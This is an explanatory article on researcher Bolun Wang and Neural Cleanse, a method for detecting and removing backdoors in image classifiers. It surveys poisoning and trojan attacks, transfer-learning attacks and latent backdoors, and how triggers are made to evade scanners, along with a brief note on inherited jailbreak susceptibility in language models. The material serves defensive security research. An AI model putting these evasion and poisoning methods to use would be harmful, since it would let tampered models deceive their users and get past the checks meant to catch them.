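# Bolun Wang and Neural Cleanse: detecting backdoors in neural networks

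## Bolun Wang and the risk in models trained by others

Bolun Wang is a computer security researcher and engineer. He is the lead author of Neural Cleanse, a method for testing whether a trained image classifier contains a backdoor, which he and six colleagues presented in 2019. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the name of the person in a photograph. A backdoor, or trojan, is behavior that someone has hidden in a model during or after training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

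Backdoors are a practical worry because many people who use a neural network did not train it. Training a large network takes more data and computing power than most organizations have, so they download a finished model or pay another company to make one. They can measure how well the model does on their own examples, but it is much harder to find out what else it might do. Wang's research on deep learning is largely about this problem.

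### Career

According to his homepage, Wang earned a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from Tsinghua University in 2013. He then took a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he worked in the SAND Lab (Systems, Algorithms, Networking and Data) under Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng.

His early papers have little to do with neural networks. Between 2014 and 2016 he co-wrote studies of an anonymous social network, websites where investors trade advice, a livestreaming service, and fake "Sybil" devices that let one attacker pose as many users of a crowdsourced map. He moved to machine learning in 2017 with a comparison of the machine-learning services that cloud companies sell. His attack on transfer learning followed in 2018 and Neural Cleanse in 2019. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on trapdoors, which are backdoors that a model's owner plants on purpose,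 and another on spotting deepfake images. His thesis was on the security and performance of deep learning, mainly the vulnerabilities that arise because the models are opaque.

On his homepage, Wang describes himself as an engineer at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, where he leads the team that protects TikTok's "Community Health" within a group called Business Risk Integrated Control. In a job advertisement, TikTok describes that group's task as limiting the damage from inauthentic behavior such as spam, fake engagement and fraud, which is close to his early research on fake devices. The homepage is undated and the newest paper on it is from December 2020, so he may have changed jobs since. He has published no views on AI risk or AI governance.

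In his talk on Neural Cleanse, Wang pointed out that people test a network on sample inputs and, if it gets those right, assume the model is correct. Nobody can test every possible input. Tools that explain individual decisions do not solve this problem, because explaining what a network did with a tested image does not predict what it will do with an untested one.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

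*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that someone has trained to answer "Bill Gates" whenever a specific symbol appears on or near a face. The symbol is the trigger, a photograph containing it is a triggered input, and "Bill Gates" is the target label. The system names people in photographs without the symbol about as accurately as a clean one would, so its buyer would see nothing wrong no matter how many ordinary photographs they tested. A rogue employee at the company that trained the model could have added the backdoor, or a stranger could have altered a public model and posted the result online as an improvement.

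An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. It exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model first. This distinction is more reliable than another that Wang and colleagues drew, that an adversarial alteration works only on the image it was made for, while a trigger works on any image. Researchers had already found "universal" perturbations that fool a network on many different images, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg noted in *BadNets* (2017).

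The method in *BadNets* only requires editing the training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, adds the trigger to copies of some training images, changes the copies' labels to the target label, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The network learns its ordinary task and also learns to give the target label to images with the trigger. Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The backdoored network's error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of digits with the trigger.

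They then trained a detector of US traffic signs, with a trigger roughly the size of a Post-it note. Whether the trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90.0% achieved by a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

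An attacker does not need the original training data. Liu and colleagues showed this soon afterwards with the Trojan Attack. The attacker takes a trained model, designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, and retrains the model to link that trigger to the target label.

People often retrain a downloaded model for their own task, but a backdoor can survive this. Gu and colleagues retrained the last few layers of their backdoored network on clean Swedish traffic signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one retrained from a clean network, and 61.6% on signs with the original trigger. When they amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger before handing over the model, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. These results show that the trigger still reduced accuracy after retraining, but they don't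 show that an attacker could control which label the network chose.

They also looked at how people obtained such models. The most popular source at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki that linked to 39 models and that an attacker could edit. Twenty-two of the linked descriptions had no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a downloaded file is the one its maker published. For one well-liked model, the checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this.

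### The 2018 attack on transfer learning

A model trained by others can be a risk even when they were all honest. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues showed this for transfer learning, the standard way to adapt a large model to a small task. A developer copies all but the last layer of a pretrained network, the Teacher, and adds a new final layer for their own labels. They then train this new network, the Student, on their own small dataset. Usually they freeze the first K layers, leaving the Teacher's weights there unchanged, and train only the rest.

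A Student needs little training data. With ten pictures of each of 65 people, a Student built on a public face-recognition network reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same network trained from scratch on those pictures did little better than guessing. But there are few good Teachers, and most are public. An attacker can therefore study the frozen part of a company's Student without seeing the Student's own weights or training data.

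The attack works because each layer of a network receives only the output of the layer before it. If two images produce identical values at layer K, the network must give them the same label, however the developer changed the later layers. To make a photograph of one person pass as a photograph of another, an attacker alters it until the Teacher's values at layer K match those for a picture of the second person.

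An exact match is rarely possible with changes too small for people to notice, so Wang and colleagues looked for the closest match within a limit. Write T(x) for the values at layer K when the Teacher processes image x. Given a source image s and a target image t, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

minimize ‖T(x′) − T(t)‖ subject to d(x′, s) < P

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean distance, d is a measure of visible difference and P is the perturbation budget. For d the researchers chose DSSIM, which compares the structure of two images and follows human perception more closely than a pixel-by-pixel difference does. It runs from 0 for identical images to 1, and for faces they set P at 0.003. To solve the problem they replaced the limit with a penalty, λ·max(d(x′, s) − P, 0)², which is zero inside the budget and climbs steeply outside it. Each image took 2,000 optimization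 steps, or about two minutes on one graphics card.

They built four Students, freezing the number of layers that gave the best accuracy for each task, and attacked each Student with 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. A targeted attack succeeds if the altered source gets the target's label, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it gets any wrong label. For untargeted attacks, they tried five possible target images and kept the closest match.

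| Student's task | Frozen layers | Accuracy on clean images | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers (102 types) | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Targeted attacks succeed less often when fewer layers are frozen, as the argument implies. An attacker can match the values just before the final decision if the developer froze every layer but the last, but if the developer retrained every layer, the attacker is matching values that the Student no longer computes. The four tasks also differ in their images, Teachers and perturbation budgets, so the table alone is not conclusive. The researchers got better evidence by targeting each layer in turn. On traffic signs, success peaked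 at layer 10, the last frozen one, and dropped on both sides of it. On faces, success was above 88% from layer 13 onward but only 1.2% at layer 10 or earlier, because early layers register edges and lines, which are hard to imitate without visible changes.

Wang and colleagues used a leading attack of the time to make ordinary adversarial examples that fooled the Teacher, but fewer than 0.3% of them also fooled the Student, which has a different final layer and different labels. Freezing fewer layers might protect the Student, but it requires more data than many developers have. With 50 pictures per person instead of 90, a face-recognition Student with two more layers unfrozen reached 19.1% accuracy, compared with 97.69% for one with only the last layer retrained.

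### Identifying the Teacher

All this assumes that the attacker knows which Teacher the Student came from. Wang and colleagues found that a few queries could reveal it if the developer had retrained only the last layer. Such a Student computes its raw scores as W·T(x) + B, where T(x) is now the output of the Teacher's second-to-last layer and W and B are the weights and constants of the new final layer. For each candidate Teacher, the attacker crafts an image that drives T(x) to zero. If the guess is right, only the constants B remain, and because these are nearly equal to one another, the Student's scores are too. If the guess is wrong, the scores vary as much as usual.

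The researchers measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality and which is 0 when all values are equal. Across seven Students with seven different Teachers, guessing the right Teacher gave coefficients of 0.058 or less, while wrong guesses gave at least 0.443. The method could even distinguish two releases of the same Google model. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower Students, but that failure is still useful to an attacker, who can move on to an easier victim.

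To see whether ordinary developers were exposed, the group followed the transfer-learning tutorials of three widely used platforms and attacked the resulting Students. Targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time for Google Cloud ML, 99.4% for Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit and 88.0% for PyTorch. For the Microsoft test, the researchers retrained only the last layer, whereas the tutorial retrained all layers by default. PyTorch's example sorts pictures of ants and bees, and with only two labels, any error counts as the targeted one.

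In the PyTorch test, 87.4% of attacks still succeeded against a Student with every layer retrained, supposedly the safe option. The researchers attributed this to brief training at a low learning rate, which had barely changed the weights. The number of frozen layers is therefore only a rough guide to the danger, because a Student's protection depends on how much its weights differ from the Teacher's. Wang's group attacked only models it had built itself and told Google, Microsoft and Facebook about the findings before publication.

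### Defenses and later attacks

The best defense that Wang and colleagues tested creates that distance deliberately. The developer unfreezes all the layers and retrains the Student on its own data, with the added requirement that the Student's values at layer K differ from the Teacher's by more than a set threshold. For faces, this cut targeted success from 92.6% to 30.87% and lowered accuracy by about three points. For irises, accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%, and targeted success fell from 100% to 12.6%. (Targeted success had been 95.9% in the main experiment.) The method for identifying the Teacher also failed on the retrained Students.

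The defense did little to stop untargeted attacks, which still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises. An attacker could no longer reliably pass as a chosen person but could still avoid recognition, which is enough for someone on a watch list. Retraining the face model took two hours instead of a few minutes. The researchers saw no clear way around the defense, since an attacker without the Student's data cannot reproduce its new weights, but they did not test an attack designed to defeat it.

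A less demanding defense, deleting random pixels before classification, reduced the success of targeted attacks on faces to about the same level but reduced accuracy more, to 91.4% rather than 95.69%. It was useless for irises, where deleting 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%.

Later attackers needed less information. The 2018 attack requires a picture from the target class, but the one in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2020) starts from the pretrained model alone and searches for inputs that the Student assigns to each of its labels with high confidence. It worked on both face and speech recognition. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), the attacker knows which public model the victim used but not the victim's data, labels or number of labels. That attack raised a Student's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same strength raised it to 44.38%, about half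 as large an increase.

The 2018 objective reappears almost unchanged in recent work on encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features for other models to use. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to alter any image so that its features match those of one chosen picture, without knowing what task the victim's model performs. When the attacker and the victim used the same image collection, targeted success averaged between 94.79% and 100% over ten encoders, depending on which of three collections they used. When the attacker used a collection of small everyday images and the victim's task was to recognize animals, the average was 60.83%, and the inherited weakness varied widely, with success rates for single encoders from 21.20% to 98.25%.

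Designers of defenses now plan for this risk. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) defends against attackers who use a public encoder to craft images that disrupt any model derived from it, even after fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports the same problem in language models. In its experiments, fine-tuned models inherited their pretrained base's susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

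## How to find and remove a backdoor with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse lets a tester check a downloaded model for a backdoor without the attacker's trigger or the poisoned training images, which the tester won't have. Wang and colleagues assume only that the tester has the model, some correctly labeled clean samples, and enough computing power to run and retrain the model. The tester can find out whether the model has a backdoor, which label the trigger produces, and roughly what the trigger looks like. The tester can then use this approximate trigger to repair the model.

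Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the infected label. In a clean face-recognition model, a single alteration that turns every photograph into "Bill Gates" has to be large, because it must outweigh the features of every other face. In a model with a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that pushes every input into the infected label is no larger than the trigger. Attackers keep triggers small so that people won't notice them. A tester can therefore measure how large a change each label requires and look for one that requires a much smaller change than the rest. This only works if most labels are uninfected, because the tester can only judge a label by comparing it with the others.

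Another possible sign of a backdoor is that a model's mistakes lean toward the infected label, as Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Wang's group tried looking for this in an infected traffic-sign classifier, but it consistently failed to reveal the backdoor.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

The tester takes one label at a time and searches for the smallest trigger that would send inputs of every other kind to that label. This search is trigger inversion, and its result is the reversed trigger. A trigger has two parts. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0, which leaves the pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it completely. The pattern Δ holds the replacement colors. For each label y, the tester solves

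minimize over m and Δ: loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|, for clean images x

where f is the model and (1 − m)·x + m·Δ is the image with the trigger added. The loss is small when the model confidently gives these images the label y. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid square of 4×4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ determines how heavily a large mask counts against a solution. Earlier attackers used masks of only 0s and 1s, but allowing values in between lets the optimizer change the mask gradually.

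If λ is too high, the search produces a tiny mask that doesn't work, and if it is too low, the mask is larger than necessary. The researchers adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The program that runs the search, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts λ at zero and gives it a small positive value once the trigger works reliably. It multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten rounds in a row with at least 99% success, and divides it by about 1.8 after ten in a row below 99%. It keeps the smallest mask that met the target, and stops once λ has been both raised and lowered and 20 rounds have passed without the mask shrinking by more than 1%.

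Because of this adjustment, reversed triggers work nearly every time even for clean classes, so only the size of the mask can indicate a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that when Neural Cleanse was tested on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the reversed triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time for both clean and backdoored classes.

The search can also get stuck on a poor solution. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), one reversed trigger for a classifier of everyday objects looked like an airplane, and the model labeled images with that trigger "airplane". A tester might notice this by looking at the reversed triggers as well as their sizes.

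Wrong settings can also cause poor detection and repair, and the researchers warn users of their code that they have seen several such cases. One setting specifies the range of the model's input pixel values, for example from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1. If it is wrong, the images are on a different scale from those used in training. If no mask reaches 99% success, the program saves the last one, so a tester should check its recorded success rate before comparing it with the others.

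### Comparing the labels

The tester now has one mask size for each label and needs to decide whether any is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values barely affect. The tester finds the median size, then each size's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying the result by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by this scaled figure. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

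Suppose a model has ten labels with mask sizes of 12, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76. The median is 67. The distances from it are 55, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and their median is 5, or 7.41 after scaling. The first label has an index of 55/7.41 = 7.4, so the tester flags it. No other label has an index above 1.3.

Now suppose the sizes are 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76. The median is 42, which is far from all ten sizes. The median distance from it is 28.5, or 42.3 after scaling, so the first label's index is 30/42.3 = 0.7. The test flags nothing, although five labels have much smaller triggers than the rest.

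Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the test can never flag a label when there are only two. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both sizes are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the median distance. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the triggers is.

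Models with many labels have the opposite problem, which is too many false alarms. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the median. That hardly matters with ten labels, but with 1,283 it would produce about 29 false alarms. The threshold is a convention and does not suit every model. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that an index of 2 sometimes led to very high false positive rates.

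### Tests on six infected models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models. They made four by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered 1% to 2% of the image. These four models recognized handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and faces from two collections, YouTube Face with 1,283 people and PubFig with 65.

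The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models with 2,622 labels that Liu and colleagues had infected and shared. Liu's group had used the Trojan Attack, which builds its trigger around chosen neurons, and had retrained part of each network on artificial images they generated to replace the original training data. The square and watermark triggers each covered 7% of the image.

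All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all of their clean counterparts had one below 2. The result was the same when the researchers used half of the test images instead of the training images, which is closer to the data a buyer would have. But the sample was small, and no network had more than 16 layers. Qiu and colleagues later got much worse results on deeper networks.

The method was less precise at identifying infected labels. In the infected YouTube Face model it flagged the right label but also 23 clean ones, and in Trojan Square it flagged one clean label. Wang and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because these labels are easier to reach than the others and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to repair the model, but it is little help in working out what the attacker wanted.

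Scanning takes longer when a model has more labels. YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total, and the researchers estimated that a full scan of a larger model such as the Trojan ones could take up to 17 days. The search gets close to its answer early and spends most of its time refining it, so they first ran it on every label only until the list of the 100 smallest masks settled, which took 35 minutes. Then they finished the search for those 100 labels and for 100 random others, which they needed to estimate the normal spread. The whole process took 1.3 hours, found the infected label with almost the same index (3.92 instead of 3.91), and flagged nine clean labels rather than 23.

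The reversed triggers did not always resemble the attackers' own. In the four models with poisoned training data, they were in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, though some were smaller. The reversed trigger for traffic signs had size 14.7, compared with 16 for the original, and the one for PubFig had size 171, compared with 576. In the two Trojan models, the reversed triggers were in a different part of the image and were about an eleventh and a sixth of the original size. The researchers think that the Trojan Attack disturbs more neurons than it targets, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor. The search finds the smallest of these patterns, which may not be the one the attacker uses.

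### Removing the backdoor

A tester who finds a backdoor can reject the model, but there may be no other model for the task, and the tester may not have the data to train a new one. Wang and colleagues therefore tested three remedies, all of which use the reversed trigger.

One defense is to filter inputs. The tester finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the reversed trigger, and rejects any input that activates them too strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the models trained on poisoned data, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models. Because the filter leaves the backdoor in place and rejects some legitimate inputs, it is mainly useful until the model is repaired.

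Another remedy is to prune neurons by setting their output to zero. The tester starts with the neurons that respond most to the reversed trigger and stops when that trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced attack success almost to zero but also lowered accuracy by about five points. Pruning fewer neurons was not enough because others can keep the backdoor working after the most responsive ones are gone.

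The choice of which layer to prune also matters. In YouTube Face, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, which are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, and pruning it reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead reduced attack success to below 1% in all four models trained on poisoned data, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

Pruning failed to remove the backdoor from Trojan Square. After the researchers pruned 30% of the neurons, the reversed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers rely on largely different neurons, since only about a tenth of the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for either trigger did so for both. The researchers could tell that the backdoor remained because they had the original trigger. A real tester would have only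 the reversed one, and might conclude from its low success rate that the model was nearly safe.

Unlearning gave the best results. The tester retrains the model on images that carry the reversed trigger but keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The researchers used a tenth of the clean training data, added the trigger to a fifth of those images, and trained for a single pass. They used all of PubFig's training data because the dataset is so small. To see whether the trigger made a difference, they also retrained each model on clean images alone. The attack success rates below are for the attacker's original trigger.

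| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean images only | Accuracy before | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig (faces) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
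| Trojan Square (faces) | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

Unlearning reduced attack success to 6.7% or less in every model, including the two that had resisted the other remedies. Accuracy fell most on traffic signs, from 96.5% to 92.9%. Retraining on clean images alone lowered it slightly more, to 92.0%, so the loss probably came from the brief retraining, not the trigger. Accuracy rose in the Trojan models because the attack had lowered it from 77.2%.

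Retraining on clean images alone had almost no effect on the backdoors from poisoned data, but it removed most or all of those from the Trojan Attack. According to the researchers, this is because the Trojan Attack depends on a few specific neurons, which ordinary retraining easily resets, while poisoned data changes every layer of the network.

Unlearning took between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. The researchers retrained on images from the original training sets. Someone who has downloaded a model may not have those images, although the researchers found that the amount of data made little difference. A success rate of 6.7% also still lets an attacker through about once in 15 attempts, which may be too often for a system that controls who enters a building.

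### Attacks the researchers tried on their own method

Wang and colleagues also changed the attack to see what would defeat the method. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly colored pixels, the method still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried.

Larger triggers did help attackers avoid detection. On 32×32-pixel traffic-sign images, the infected label no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14×14, or about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much images must be changed for the model to assign them a clean label. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits but 39% for YouTube Face, where a single pattern has to override the features of more than a thousand people. Larger triggers are easier for people to see, but the researchers acknowledged that an attacker might find a way to make one inconspicuous.

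An attacker can also infect many labels, each with its own trigger. Small masks are then too common to be outliers, as in the second invented example. The outlier test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. The limit was three of ten labels for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

In these cases, the search still found the correct trigger for every infected label in the traffic-sign model. These triggers were all smaller than the ones it found for clean labels, so a careful tester could spot them by eye. A tester can also skip the outlier test and repair every label as a precaution. When the researchers infected all 43 traffic-sign labels and then unlearned all 43 reverse-engineered triggers, average attack success fell to 2.83%.

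If several triggers lead to the same label, one search finds only one of them, and a single repair can leave the others working. The researchers tested nine triggers on the traffic signs, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. They had to repeat the search and repair three times before every trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

Triggers that work only on some source labels take the most computation to detect. One might, for example, turn stop signs into speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. The ordinary search looks for a trigger that works on everything, so it can miss these. The researchers instead searched separately for each pair of source and target labels and compared the mask sizes across pairs. This worked in their one experiment, on a digit model with a single infected pair. But it multiplies the running time by the number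 of labels, so the 5.2-hour search on YouTube Face would take about nine months. They suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would add much less time, but left its evaluation to future work.

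## Where Neural Cleanse fails and how later scanners respond

Neural Cleanse can find a backdoor only if one small pattern sends almost every image to a label the model already has. Within two years of its publication, researchers had built backdoors that violate each of these requirements. Later scanners drop some of the requirements but usually add others.

### Triggers that work only on some images

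Bolun Wang's group had tested only one model whose trigger worked on a single source class. Tang, Wang and colleagues studied such triggers on a much larger scale in *Demon in the Variant* (2019). A model with this kind of backdoor responds to the combination of the trigger and the features of the source class, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. In their traffic-sign classifiers, the triggers worked on more than 96% of images from the source class and on 4.7% to 12.1% of images from other classes.

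The ordinary Neural Cleanse search misses most of these triggers. Tang's group ran the original code on 1,376 traffic-sign classifiers, each with one infected label out of 43. It flagged the infected label in only 89 of them (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 clean labels, more than two per model and 5.4% of all clean labels. Because the two rates were so close, a flag was of little help in identifying the infected label.

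The much slower search over pairs of labels might catch them. Tang and colleagues proposed a different fix, SCAn, which examines the training images. For each image, it takes the values at the model's second-to-last layer and treats them as a sum, μ + ε, where μ depends on the class and ε covers variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that ε is distributed the same way in every class. Images in a clean class share one μ, but an infected class also contains the attacker's mislabeled images, which have a second μ. SCAn uses a statistical test to check whether two groups fit a class better than one. This is useful to a company that trains a model on outside data, but not to someone who downloads a finished model.

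A trigger can also work on every kind of image but only some of the time. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) compares ordinary backdoors with versions that have a lower attack success rate. Neural Cleanse identified the infected label in the ordinary version, but in the weaker one the label's reversed trigger was about as large as those of clean labels. This is probably because Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works almost every time, and the attacker's own trigger no longer does. An attacker who can try several times may not mind the lower success rate.

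### Triggers that are not small patches

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) replaced the fixed trigger with a different one for every image. A small network generates each trigger, and the model learns to ignore triggers made for other images. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. When the researchers put triggers on the wrong images, the models still gave the correct label 88% to 97% of the time. All three models had an anomaly index below 2, so they passed Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that works on all the images and can't find one here.

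The following year, the same researchers used a slight warping of the whole image as the trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021). They trained 40 people to spot altered traffic signs, then asked them to judge a mixture of altered and genuine ones. The participants were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse caught a first version of the attack because those models had learned stray pixel patterns left by the warping rather than the warp itself. After the researchers changed the training, the models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets, and on two of them the backdoored model looked less suspicious than the clean one.

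A fixed trigger can also evade detection if it changes every pixel slightly, as the one in *Checkerboard* (2026) does. Neural Cleanse gave the two models tested anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12. It measures a trigger by how much of the image its mask covers, so it favors small patches over faint patterns that cover the whole image.

Zhenting Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) responded in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* by moving the search from the pixels to the model's internal features. However a trigger changes the image, it must produce internal features that the later layers treat as a sign of the target label. Since the trigger works whatever else the image contains, some of these features should have nearly the same values in every triggered image.

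Their scanner, FeatureRE, splits the model in two, usually at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns the features into a label. FeatureRE then searches for a mask m, which now selects features instead of pixels, and for a transformation F, a neural network that can alter the whole image. For each target label y, it solves

minimize over F and m: loss(y, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t)), for clean images x

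where t is the average of the selected features over the transformed images F(x). The solution has to meet three limits. The transformed image must look much like the original, the selected features must vary little from one transformed image to the next, and the mask may cover only a small share of the features (5% by default). If the result gives the target label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE declares the model infected.

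Unlike Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE does not compare labels, so it can detect models in which most labels are infected. In a test where every label was a target, it found nine of ten infected models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. In the main tests, it classified 93% of models correctly on average, using ten clean images per class. The researchers also repaired infected models by reversing the sign of the selected features, which reduced average attack success from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy.

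FeatureRE's developers then tried to defeat it by training a backdoor whose features were entangled with ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for a model with an ordinary backdoor.

### Scanning without clean images or with less computation

Like Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect (2019) searches for a small trigger, but it needs no clean images. It reconstructs substitute training data from the model, then trains a generator to produce candidate triggers for each label and looks for labels whose triggers are unusually small.

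K-Arm, published in 2021, spends less time on labels that are unlikely to be infected. It treats the labels like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. After a short search on each label, it gives most of the remaining steps to the labels whose triggers look most promising, and occasionally tries another in case the early results were misleading. Neural Cleanse's shortcut also drops unpromising labels, but only once, after a first pass over all of them.

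Wang, Mei and colleagues tested both scanners alongside FeatureRE and ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to see whether any pushes the model toward one label. They used 20 infected and 20 clean classifiers of everyday objects for each kind of trigger. The table shows how many models out of 20 each scanner flagged.

| Models tested | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
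| Infected, fixed patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Infected, image filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Infected, warping | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Infected, different trigger for each image | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

K-Arm's faster search made no mistakes on fixed patches but found only two of the 20 models with input-dependent triggers, because it looks for a different kind of trigger. The FeatureRE paper reports this comparison, which used the other scanners' default settings and did not include Neural Cleanse.

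Neural Cleanse still requires a lot of computation for models with many labels. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested it on a classifier with 1,000 labels but scanned only 100 of them to save time. The 100 deliberately included the infected label, but the scan still flagged the wrong ones. A tester who picked 100 labels at random would leave out the infected one nine times out of ten.

### Backdoors for labels that do not exist yet

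A scan of every label cannot find a backdoor whose target label is missing from the model. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and two colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can plant such a "latent" backdoor in a Teacher model. All four had also worked on Neural Cleanse.

Suppose the Teacher recognizes celebrities and the attacker wants to impersonate a company's employee. The attacker alters the Teacher so that the trigger produces the same values at an inner layer as the employee's face does. The Teacher has no label for the employee, so the trigger has no target label there. The company then uses the Teacher to build a Student that recognizes its staff. The Student's frozen layers still give the trigger and the employee's face the same values, and the Student's new label for the employee completes the backdoor. Bolun Wang's 2018 attack relied on the same property of frozen layers but left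 the Teacher unchanged.

The researchers tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. With at most 50 pictures of the target, it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. With a single picture, average success ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. The Students were about as accurate as those built from clean Teachers, except on faces, where accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

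Attackers do not need to know in advance who their target will be. The researchers imagined an attacker who wants to fool a future White House face-recognition system and plants backdoors for several likely presidents. With backdoors for nine politicians in one Teacher model, the attack still worked 60% of the time.

Yao and colleagues tried four defenses on the face-recognition task:

- **Neural Cleanse** could not scan the Teacher for a label it did not have. On the Student, it produced a reversed trigger that looked very different from the real one.
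- **Fine-Pruning**, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, began to reduce attack success only after a quarter of the neurons were gone. By the end, accuracy had fallen below 11.5%.
- **Blurring the input** reduced attack success to below 20%, but accuracy fell below 65%.
- **Retraining more layers** stopped the attack completely if it included any layer before the one that held the backdoor.

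The result for Neural Cleanse is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reversed trigger that doesn't resemble the original doesn't prove that the scan would miss the backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged both Trojan Attack models even though its reversed triggers for them also looked nothing like the originals. A poor match could still make a repair less reliable.

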